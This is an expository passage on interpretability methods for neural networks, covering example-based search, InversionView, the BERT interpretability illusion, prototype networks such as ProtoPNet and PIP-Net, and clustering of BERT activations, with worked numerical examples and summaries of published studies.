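Suppose the query set is the retriever and the poodle, and the corpus has 10,000 photographs, of which 10% show dogs and 20% show grass. The method treats each feature's share of the corpus as if it had been observed in two imaginary items, then adds the query items. Both query items show dogs, so the estimate for "dog" rises from 0.1 to (2 × 0.1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.55. A photograph with a dog gets a factor of 0.55/0.1 = 5.5, and one without a dog gets 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Both query items also show grass, so that estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the factors are 3 with grass and 0.5 without.

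| Photograph | Factor for "dog" | Factor for "grass" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 5.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Dog indoors | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Sheep on grass | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cat indoors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The dog indoors scores higher than the sheep on grass because dogs are rarer in this corpus, which agrees with the size principle. The analyst can also see which features the query set made important. In one experiment, Ghahramani and Heller represented researchers by the words in their conference papers, without topic labels, and used two names, Smola and Schölkopf, as the query. The words most associated with the resulting group included "vector", "support" and "kernel", which point to support vector machines, a type of classifier.

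They compared the method with Google Sets, a web tool that inspired it, on six queries about words and films. Between 81.5% and 96.7% of 30 participants preferred the method's results, depending on the query. They acknowledge that the task has no ground truth, since people disagree about what belongs in a set. The preferences show that the results looked sensible, but not that the method recovered the set a user had in mind.

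These experiments used words and film ratings, not a network's activations. An analyst could apply the same score to a network by treating each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a feature that is present or absent. The factors would then show which entries the examples had in common.

### Contrast examples and differences of means

An analyst can also compare the query with a contrast example, a copy with one property changed, such as the same retriever on carpet instead of grass. If the activation hardly changes, the layer's similarities at that point probably have little to do with grass. If it changes a lot, the difference between the two activations gives a rough direction for the change from grass to carpet.

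One pair rarely isolates a property, because editing a photograph also changes its colours and shadows. Averaging over several pairs helps. The difference of means is

**v** = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

In this invented example, the layer has only three dimensions and the first pair is the retriever:

| Pair | On grass | On carpet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
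| 1 | (5, 4, 1) | (5, 1, 2) | (0, 3, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3, 6) | (3, 1, 6) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Average | (3, 4, 3) | (3, 1, 3) | (0, 3, 0) |

The third coordinate changes in opposite directions in the first two pairs, so it averages out. A search with the retriever's own activation, (5, 4, 1), would rank the corpus mostly by the first coordinate, which the change from grass to carpet doesn't affect. Ranking by dot product with **v** uses only the second coordinate.

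The two groups don't have to be matched pairs, but unmatched groups can differ in other ways. Suppose each property adds its own fixed vector to the activation. If dogs appear in 90% of the photographs with grass and 40% of those without, then the difference of means, **v**, contains half of the "dog" vector as well as the "grass" vector. Matching removes this error because each dog appears in both groups. Even without perfect matching, the difference of means can be a good estimate, as it was in Pahde and colleagues' tests with planted concepts.

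A contrast example usually requires the analyst to decide what to change, so it tests a guess the analyst has already made. The method becomes more exploratory if the analyst chooses pairs that look alike to a person but that the network classifies differently, such as cows it classifies correctly and cows it classifies as horses. The items that score highest and lowest along the average difference between the paired representations might then suggest a property nobody had considered. The analyst could project that property out and search again.

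### Finding every input with a similar activation

A contrast example tests one change at a time, whereas *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) tries to show all the changes that would leave an activation almost the same. It starts from the idea that the information in an activation is what all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation have in common. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give nearly the same activation, and sentences about anyone else give a different one, the activation carries the information that the subject is John and little else.

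For a query input with activation **z**_q, they define the ε-preimage as

B = { x : D(f(x), **z**_q) ≤ ε }

Here f(x) is the network's activation for input x, D is a distance measure, and ε is a threshold. In most of their experiments, D is the Euclidean distance divided by the length of **z**_q, and ε is 0.1, so an input belongs to the set if its activation differs from the query's by at most 10% of the query activation's length.

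Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, adjusted an image until its representation matched a target, while favouring images that looked natural. They produced four different reconstructions of one photograph from the same 1,000 numbers in a classifier's last layer. The differences between the reconstructions show what the layer does not record.

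Text has far too many possible inputs to check each one, so Huang and colleagues generate candidates with a decoder, a separate language model trained to reproduce an input from its activation. The procedure is:

1. Run many inputs through the network under study, and store their activations.
2. Train the decoder to write out each input when given its activation.
3. Give the decoder the query activation and generate many inputs, with some randomness so that they vary.
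4. Run each generated input through the original network and measure the distance between its activation and the query's.
5. Compare the inputs within ε of the query with those outside it.

The fourth step guarantees correctness, because an input belongs to the set only if the original network gives it a similar activation. Completeness is harder to ensure. If the decoder wrote only sentences about John when sentences about Mary would have matched equally well, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the activation identifies John.

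Huang and colleagues tested completeness on a small network trained to add three-digit numbers, where they could examine all 810,000 possible inputs. For each of eight query activations, the decoder gave a reasonable probability to every input within the threshold. In their other experiments, they wrote inputs that contradicted their interpretation of the set. All of these fell outside the threshold, consistent with that interpretation.

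### Following a letter count through two layers

Their clearest demonstration uses a two-layer network that counts letters. It receives a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to answer 8, because "v" appears eight times before the bar. The network was right 99.53% of the time on new strings.

In one query, the letter to count was "g", and it appeared three times. Huang and colleagues looked at the activation at that letter partway through the first layer. Every generated input within the threshold also had "g" as the letter to count, but the counts varied, and two inputs containing four copies were closer to the query than one containing three. The layer's feed-forward step, which transforms the activation at each position separately, made differences in count much larger in representation space, so only inputs with three copies remained within the threshold.

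In the second layer, the network copies information from the letter to the colon, where it produces its answer. The inputs that matched the activation copied to the colon still had a count of three, but the letter being counted varied, including "c", "m" and others. The network no longer needed the letter's identity to produce its answer, and most of that information was gone.

They checked this account with contrast examples in which a single character before the bar was different, which changed the count. They copied activations from the contrast example into the original run and measured the effect on the answer. Replacing the activation on either side of the proposed route, at the letter or at the colon, accounted for the whole change, and replacing the other one as well had almost no further effect. This is stronger evidence than a readable list because it shows that the network used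 the information it carried along that route.

In the addition network, Huang and colleagues found that activations sometimes recorded the two digits in a column separately and sometimes recorded only their sum. They found the sum alone only when the digits added up to 9, so 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4 were interchangeable. When a column adds up to 9, a carry from the column on its right also causes a carry to the left, and they suggest that the network treats these pairs alike because this case needs special handling. Someone designing a probe might have tested for the digits or their sum, but would have had little reason to single out sums of 9.

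InversionView also works on GPT-2 small, a language model whose behaviour was already partly understood. Earlier researchers had identified 26 components involved in working out which of two people a sentence should name next. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and the text stops at "John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". InversionView suggested a different interpretation for only three of these components, all three of which had been difficult to interpret with earlier methods. The results for the largest model tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters, were preliminary.

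Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, criticises methods that search for one matching input, because many inputs can match and the result depends on the starting point and the method's assumptions about which inputs are plausible. Generating a varied set of inputs avoids relying on one arbitrary match, but the set still depends on the decoder's training data. A decoder trained only on addition problems will write only addition problems, so the set can't show whether very different text would also match.

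### Choosing the threshold

A threshold has a clear advantage over a fixed number of neighbours because it can show when differences in distance are too small to matter. In the addition network, Huang and colleagues examined the activation at the plus sign after "982". The closest generated inputs began with numbers such as 986, 985 and 987, so a list of the ten nearest neighbours would have suggested that the activation records the first two digits. But inputs beginning with 180 or 402 were also within 0.008 of the query, far inside the usual threshold of 0.1, and replacing the activation had a negligible effect on the network's answers.

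The choice of ε can still change the interpretation. For another activation, taken while the network was adding 550 and 737, the generated inputs support these readings:

| Threshold | What the matching inputs have in common |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 |
| 0.05 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 7, in either order |
| 0.1 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 6 or 7 |
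| 0.14 | At least one number starts with 5 |

Huang and colleagues say that these readings agree and differ only in how much detail they ignore. That is true of this example, where every reading follows from the one above it. But they choose a reading by varying ε until they can read coherent concepts from the set, then adjusting it if the resulting account of the network seems implausible. Coherence is therefore a poor test of the method, because it is partly what they selected for. Their replacement experiments provide an independent check on the final account. Reporting the readings at several values of ε would also show how much the account depends on that choice.

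### One neuron and four collections of text

Even when the sentences that most activate a neuron share a coherent theme, that theme may come mostly from the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language network, and listed the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

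For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages for question answering, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. An analyst with only one of these collections would have had a clear interpretation of the neuron that seemed well supported. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct themes each.

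One experiment measured how often people find themes by showing sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators, who didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. It also included random directions in representation space, for which the top sentences are those whose representations have the largest dot product with the direction.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a theme | Only one did |
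|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The random directions yielded themes as often as the neurons did, so a readable theme is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. Relying on one reader is also risky, because a single reader would have found a theme in about a third of the random-sentence cases, counting half of those where the annotators disagreed.

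Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each. Nearby sentences also tend to have related meanings, which gives the top ten sentences a theme even if the direction has none. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others, with one recording an average of 1.6 themes per direction and another 0.56.

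Some of the difference between collections comes from unusual sentences, which appear in the top ten for many neurons, much as hubs appear in many results of a neighbour search. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of that collection's top-ten entries, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the themes still changed between collections when the researchers removed these sentences.

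BERT does seem to have some directions whose meaning holds across different kinds of text. Within any one collection, between 23% and 30% of the tested pairs of neuron and word showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

Neighbour lists from a query example, which the study didn't test, depend even more directly on nearby sentences having related meanings. Almost any starting point in a space like BERT's should return a list with a readable theme, whether or not the network uses that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking interpretations on several datasets. For a search by example, that means running the same query on different corpora to see which themes recur, and mixing in lists from random starting points without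 telling the reader which is which.

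## Prototype networks

A search by example can return neighbours that share a clear theme, even when that theme has no effect on the network's decision. Prototype networks address this by making the comparison with examples part of the classifier. They assign a class based on how close the input, or part of it, is to the network's prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models.

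### From a photograph to a species

Suppose ProtoPNet receives a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. It reaches a decision in five steps:

1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier turn the photograph into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with one activation in each cell. Each activation has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. The network measures the Euclidean distance d from each of the 49 activations to each prototype. There are ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all.
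3. It turns each distance into a similarity score, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small positive number ε keeps the score finite when d is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. It adds up the 2,000 remaining scores once for each species, using different weights each time, and converts the totals into probabilities.

With natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these scores:

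| Distance d | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.22 |

The score falls steeply and then flattens out as distance grows, so only very close matches add much to a total. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the sparrow photograph scores 3.954 against a prototype from a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against one from a Brewer's sparrow's head. With this ε, those scores correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55. If these were the only two prototypes, and each counted only towards its own species, the network would give "clay-coloured sparrow" a probability of 92%.

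ProtoPNet keeps one score per prototype in step 4, so it can register that a feature is present but not how often it occurs. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the design's limits, along with its inability to represent relations between parts. A count such as "more than three spots" could affect the decision only if the activation in a single cell already recorded it.

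### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training requires a species label for each photograph but no labels for heads, wings or colours. In the first stage, the network adjusts its convolutional layers and its prototypes together to reduce the sum

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. To compute the cluster cost, Clst, the network finds the smallest squared distance from any cell of a photograph to any prototype of the right species, and averages this over the training set. The separation cost, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of the wrong species. If a photograph's closest cell is at a squared distance of 0.02 from a prototype of its own species and 0.31 from the nearest prototype of another, it contributes 0.02 to the first average and −0.31 to Sep. Training therefore draws photographs towards their own species'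 prototypes and pushes them away from the others.

During this stage, the weights in the final sum stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. Chen and colleagues point out that the negative weights and the separation cost both favour concepts characteristic of one species and absent from the rest. A feature that many species share, such as a hooked beak, makes a poor prototype even if the network represents it clearly. The prototypes therefore give a selective account of what the network has learned.

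The second stage replaces each prototype with the activation of the nearest patch from any training photograph of its species. Each prototype then corresponds to a piece of a photograph, which the network can display. To find the piece, the network enlarges the prototype's map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels.

Replacing the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction will not change if the prototypes move only a little and the top-scoring species leads by at least 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). The variable m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is always more than 13.8, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

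The third stage adjusts the weights in the final sum, pushing those that link a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. The finished network then relies mostly on what a bird resembles rather than what it doesn't. Chen and colleagues tried the method with six classifiers on cropped bird photographs. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same classifier without prototypes, and it was higher for two of the six.

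### What changes compared with a search

In a search by example, the analyst chooses the query and the corpus and can change either at any time. ProtoPNet compares images with a set of prototypes that is fixed once training ends. Each prototype belongs to a class, and the network classifies an image by summing its similarity scores with all the prototypes. The analyst can't search with an arbitrary image region, but can inspect the 2,000 prototypes without having to think of a query.

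The fixed sum also makes it easy to calculate the effect of removing a prototype from a trained ProtoPNet. If the prototype adds 3.954 to a total, removing it subtracts exactly that amount. Yadav and Chaudhuri, by contrast, had to retrain networks to find out whether removing a neighbour would change a prediction. However, the subtraction doesn't measure the effect of the training photograph that supplied the prototype, because without it, training might have produced a nearly identical prototype from another photograph.

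*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree with a prototype at each branching point. The network finds the patch of the photograph closest to that prototype and computes exp(−d), where d is the distance between them. If d is 0.5, the photograph goes right with a weight of 0.61 and left with a weight of 0.39. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the influence of its endpoint on the answer. A simplified tree for the 200 bird species has about 200 prototypes and uses about eight of them per photograph. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

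ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to particular species, so they can represent features that several species share. However, words like "red chest" come from people looking at the patches, since the network computes only distances. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, treats using prototypes in predictions as a separate design choice from giving them a meaning that a person can recognise.

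### Moving a head to a stomach

ProtoPNet's explanations show a prototype and the image region that matched it, and leave the viewer to see why they are alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this works only if the network and a person rate the same patches as similar. They designed one experiment for each way the ratings could differ.

For the first, they trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs. In correctly classified test photographs, they chose a prototype that had matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it elsewhere. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice.

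In their examples, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach after the change, with a higher score than it had for the head, and the network still classified the species correctly. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93% for another.

Similar noise can make ordinary classifiers give wrong answers, and Hoffmann and colleagues say the result isn't very surprising. It shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but not that unaltered photographs often produce absurd matches.

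Including such noise in training as a remedy cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few users would accept that loss of accuracy for explanations that someone could still manipulate in about three cases out of ten.

### Do people see the same similarities?

Deliberate noise is an extreme case, but *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people agree with the matches on ordinary photographs. People recruited online rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, so the scores barely predicted what people would find similar.

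Their result for ProtoPNet is less clear. They compared rankings, because the model's scores aren't comparable between photographs, and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks where agreement would give a negative correlation. Neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), but ten data points would give these p-values for correlations of this size, and a test that small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

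With these explanations, participants also found 54% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions convincing, and 63% of ProtoTree's. Retrieved neighbours often mislead people in the same way. When participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four using only the explanations, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset and for using a fine-grained rating scale, which people may interpret differently. They also object to the rectangles around prototypes, which can include parts of the bird when the high scores are all in the background. In their study, they outlined the high-scoring area instead and covered six prototype networks and three datasets.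 Participants saw two examples at a time and chose the better one, both or neither.

| Network | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

People accepted nearly all of the prototypes from TesNet, which forces the prototypes within a class to point in different directions. But they accepted fewer than half of each network's matches. ProtoTree is the best example of this gap, since most of its prototypes looked clear but only about a third of its matches did. Reading a list of prototypes is therefore a poor way to predict which images will match them.

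Davoodi and colleagues suggest that prototypes can be poor matches because a classifier only needs an image to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if it is far from all of them. Suppose the best patch in a photograph of a cat is at a distance of 3 from the cat prototype and 4 from the dog prototype. ProtoPNet's formula gives scores of 0.11 and 0.06, so the photograph is classified as a cat even though neither prototype is a good match. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype for each of seven classes of cats and dogs, although those prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

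People were better at predicting a network's answer from its prototypes. When participants saw a photograph's ten highest-scoring prototypes with their classes, they correctly guessed ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time, but only 49% of the time for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. The test included only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to produce the network's usual answer, as they were for just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

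Davoodi and colleagues' instructions for judging prototypes asked for patches that contained identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else. This is reasonable if the aim is a sensible explanation, but it is less suited to discovery, because a prototype that exposed an unexpected reliance on watermarks or background would count as a failure.

### Prototypes that mix concepts or repeat each other

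Showing more examples may solve part of the problem. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) displays each prototype with several training patches instead of one, so that a viewer might notice that they are all the same shade of blue. The prototype becomes a short list of neighbours, which helps for the same reason that a second example helps in a search, but viewers still have to work out the concept themselves.

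Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks from 2019 to 2025 and found that the main open problems were the quality and number of prototypes. A match between an image patch and a prototype doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the score. One ProtoPNet in the survey was trained on pictures of neighbourhoods with high and low house prices, where a researcher might hope to find something new, but its patches were so large that each contained several things that could have affected the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues also report that training the same design again can produce quite different prototypes, so anyone claiming a discovery should check that it appears in more than one run.

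Prototypes may also repeat each other. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), they tend to cluster on the single most useful region unless the design prevents it. If all ten prototypes for a species show its head, they provide no information about its wings or surroundings. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin (2026) tries to prevent this by linking each prototype to its own attention component, a part of the network that selects which regions to use. The method reached 81.69% accuracy on the bird dataset.

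*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and the newer PIP-Net on four datasets, using 22 measures. PIP-Net uses each position in its activations as a prototype, instead of having separate prototype vectors. A softmax encourages each patch to belong to only one prototype, and training also encourages two altered copies of the same patch to match the same prototype.

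PIP-Net did best overall, with 74.0% accuracy on birds compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. These figures are lower than those originally published, partly because Schlinge and colleagues gave all three networks the same coarse 7 by 7 grid. In all three, a prototype often seemed to show one concept in a single photograph but matched several parts of the bird across the test set.

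Schlinge and colleagues also tried a clean-up step that Chen and colleagues proposed, which deletes prototypes whose nearest patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. It lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take this as a sign that the deleted prototypes mattered, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs. For discovery, it would still be sensible to look at those prototypes before deleting them, because an analyst might want to find an unexpected reliance on background.

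### Letting users split a prototype

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that lets users correct PIP-Net prototypes that mix concepts. It first looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form at least two separate groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. The user sorts the patches into concept A, concept B or something else. The method then copies the prototype and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to B, while keeping nearly everything else in the network the same.

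A study with 54 people tested the method on images of birds, cars and pets. Users agreed that 71% to 92% of the selected prototypes were inconsistent, depending on the dataset, and rated 80% to 88% of the split ones as more consistent than before. On birds, an automatic version raised purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. On a set of artificial birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

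The first step could help with discovery because it groups patches without concept labels. The second step moves the network towards the user's concepts. If a prototype matches both heads and wings, the network may have failed to distinguish them, or it may have detected something they share, such as a colour or a pattern of barring. Splitting the prototype by body part would remove the evidence for a shared feature. Michalski and colleagues aim to make explanations fit a user's understanding, which is a reasonable goal but differs from discovery. An analyst looking for unanticipated concepts should record the original groups and try to explain them before splitting any.

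Elhadri and colleagues describe a related method that lets users flag misleading prototypes and then trains the network not to learn them again. They warn that such feedback can reduce accuracy when the network's useful features don't match human intuition.

### Learning prototypes before the labels

Class labels restrict what most prototypes can represent. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, remove this restriction from the first stage of training. They work mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and proceed as follows:

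1. A network compares each unlabelled ECG with a set of prototypes, which gives a list of similarity scores.
2. Training makes these lists similar for two ECGs from the same patient and different for ECGs from different patients. An extra term keeps the prototypes spread out.
3. Once a labelled dataset is available, an algorithm assigns a fixed number of prototypes to each diagnosis.
4. The method replaces each assigned prototype with the closest real example that has the same diagnosis, much as in ProtoPNet, and trains a final layer to make predictions.

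On six ECG datasets, this approach outperformed prototype networks trained with labels when labels were scarce, in some cases with as few as 256 labelled recordings. With further training of the prototypes, it also outperformed those networks on the full datasets. People rated its prototypes and explanations more favourably than those learned directly from labels. Song and colleagues suggest that recurring patterns learned without labels may be more representative.

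Of these designs, this one comes closest to a search for unanticipated concepts, because it can form prototypes without named diagnoses. Training still favors whatever stays the same across a patient's recordings, which could include a heart condition, but also the patient's build or the hospital's equipment. The assignment step then selects prototypes that fit known diagnoses, and the classifier does not use the rest. Those unused prototypes would be a good place to look for patterns that no diagnosis covers, although the reported ratings measure how good the explanations seemed, not whether anyone learned something new from them.

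### Can a prototype reveal a concept nobody named?

In a weak sense, ProtoPNet can reveal concepts that an analyst did not anticipate. Nobody labelled wing markings in its training data, yet Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to one prototype were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. An analyst who had not specified "yellow wing stripe" in advance would have found it this way, although the bird's name already suggests it.

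Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes for benign lesions shows coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A person who had never thought about these patches could see from the prototype that the network was using them as evidence that a lesion is benign.

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is a harder test because they planted a concept that is difficult to see. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces called artefacts. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all the photographs of those species, and trained three new ProtoPNets. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combined photographs from two sources.

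They then gave the networks test photographs of the compressed species, with and without compression. With compression, parts of the bird matched the prototypes strongly, and the matches looked sensible. Without it, the photographs look almost the same to a person, but the scores for those prototypes dropped sharply. Different prototypes often scored highest, so compression had not simply raised every score by the same factor.

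| Type of network | Accuracy with compression as in training | Accuracy without compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These averages understate the effect because they include the half of the species whose photographs had never been compressed and whose test photographs didn't change. If the networks were about equally accurate on both halves to begin with, their accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to between 9% and 18%.

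The networks therefore depended heavily on a concept that people can name, whether a file has been compressed, but the prototypes showed parts of birds and didn't reveal this dependence. An analyst reading the explanations would have concluded that the networks identified species by features like the head, with no reason to doubt it because the matches looked right and the accuracy was high.

The coloured patches were visible in the prototype network because its explanations highlight parts of the picture, and the patches occupied only one part. Compression affects the whole photograph, so a rectangle around a bird's head also contains artefacts, but the viewer notices the head. The same would probably be true of lighting, lens blur or the noise of a particular scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people can't easily tell when a match makes no sense.

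The researchers exposed the effect of compression by comparing two versions of the same photograph. They knew which versions to compare because they had planted the difference. Schlinge and colleagues apply a more general check. They change brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise, compression and blur all at once and measure how far the scores move. A large movement would indicate that the network relies on something other than the visible parts of the bird, but not which change was responsible. Testing the changes one at a time would show which, but the analyst would again be working through a list that somebody drew up in advance.

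Hoffmann and colleagues made the scores much steadier, though not completely stable, by compressing a random half of all photographs during training. Accuracy on normal photographs was between 76% and 78%, at most two points below that of networks trained without compression. The remedy for deliberate noise reduced accuracy far more. But the remedy for compression has the same limitation, since someone would only think to try it if they already suspected compression.

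An analyst without that suspicion could still search a large mixed collection for the patches nearest to each prototype, then check the source, format and camera of the files containing them. If a "head" prototype matched heads only in files from one source, the analyst would have a reason to investigate that source, even if the photographs looked normal.

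## Grouping activations with clusters and sparse dictionaries

Clustering requires neither a query, as search by example does, nor class labels, as most prototype networks do. The analyst stores the activations of a whole corpus, and an algorithm groups those that lie close together. The result maps every region that the corpus covers, including regions nobody would have thought to search from, rather than just the neighbours of one word. Someone still has to interpret the groups, and there may be thousands of them.

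### A thousand groups in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, made such a map of BERT, the language network that Bolukbasi and colleagues had also studied. They took 250,000 random sentences from news articles and left out function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times, which left about 210,000 words in context. They recorded each one's activation at every layer and clustered the activations from each layer separately.

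Their algorithm, agglomerative hierarchical clustering, starts with every activation in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. It chooses the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between activations and the centres of their groups. For groups A and B, with n_A and n_B members and centres **c**_A and **c**_B, the increase is

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖**c**_A − **c**_B‖²

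Suppose there are four activations of one number each: 1, 2, 6 and 9. Merging 1 and 2 increases the total squared distance to group centres by ½ × 1² = 0.5, less than merging any other pair would, and gives a group centred on 1.5. Adding 6 to this group would increase the total by ⅔ × 4.5² = 13.5, whereas merging 6 with 9 increases it by ½ × 3² = 4.5, so 6 joins 9. An analyst who wants two groups stops there. The sequence of mergers forms a tree, which shows which groups would have merged next.

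Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 groups. Three annotators read a random 279 groups from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful, which meant they could identify a linguistic relation between the words. They also judged that 142 of 187 groups would still be meaningful if combined with their sibling in the tree, such as a group of American rock bands with a group of British ones. Of the 174 different labels they used, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax.

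The 87.1% is hard to interpret on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people also find themes in the top sentences for random directions in BERT, so almost any way of dividing the space into compact regions might give mostly readable groups. The annotations are good evidence that BERT's neighbourhoods are coherent, but much weaker evidence that the network's computation depends on the boundaries between these 1,000 clusters.

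### Comparing the groups with standard categories

Dalvi and colleagues also tagged the words automatically with existing categories and counted a group as matching a category if at least 90% of its words had that tag.

| Type of category | Matching groups out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tag | 96 |
| Grammatical role (CCG tag) | 87 |
| Position in a phrase | 63 |
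| WordNet, a database of word meanings | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| LIWC, a set of psychological word lists | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broader ones, the share of groups that matched rose from 30% to 50%.

Many of the unmatched groups have ordinary explanations, so a group isn't a discovery just because it is unmatched. One mixes singular and plural nouns for food and plants, and it fails to match only because the tags separate singular from plural. Another contains compound words, a category that is easy to describe but was not on the list. The annotators could not make sense of others. Dalvi and colleagues say that BERT may have learned relations that people can't understand, but the algorithm may also have put unrelated words together.

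Groups that match the same tag can differ in ways the tag misses. Two groups of decimal numbers both match the tag for cardinal numbers, but one contains percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and the other contains amounts of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". The two groups are siblings in the tree, so the layer represents decimals as similar but still separates them by use. A probe for cardinal numbers could have scored well without showing this. The separation may arise simply because BERT uses the context on both sides of a number, and the word after it usually indicates which kind it is.

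Another group combines words for female relatives, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with the jobs "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence praising welfare staff for their "good housekeeping" in finding an error, though nothing in the sentence indicates whether the staff are women. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates these roles with women and warn that predictions based on such associations could be unfair. The clustering doesn't test whether any prediction uses them. "Housekeeping" may also be in the group mainly because it resembles "housekeeper". Contrast examples that change only the sex of the people mentioned would help to separate these explanations.

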